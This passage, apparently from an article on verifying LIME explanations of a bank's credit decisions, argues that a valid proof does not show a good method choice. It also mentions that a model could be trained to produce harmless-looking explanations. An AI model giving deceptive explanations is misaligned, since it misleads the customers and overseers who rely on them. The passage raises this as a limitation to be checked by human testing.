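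A valid proof also doesn't show that the method was a good choice. If a bank commits to a LIME neighbourhood so wide that the explanation gives double the raise a customer actually needs, the proof only confirms that the bank followed its method to the wrong figure. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that the proof can't rule out a model trained to produce harmless-looking explanations. Someone with access to the model would have to test it and approve the method and settings before the bank commits to them.
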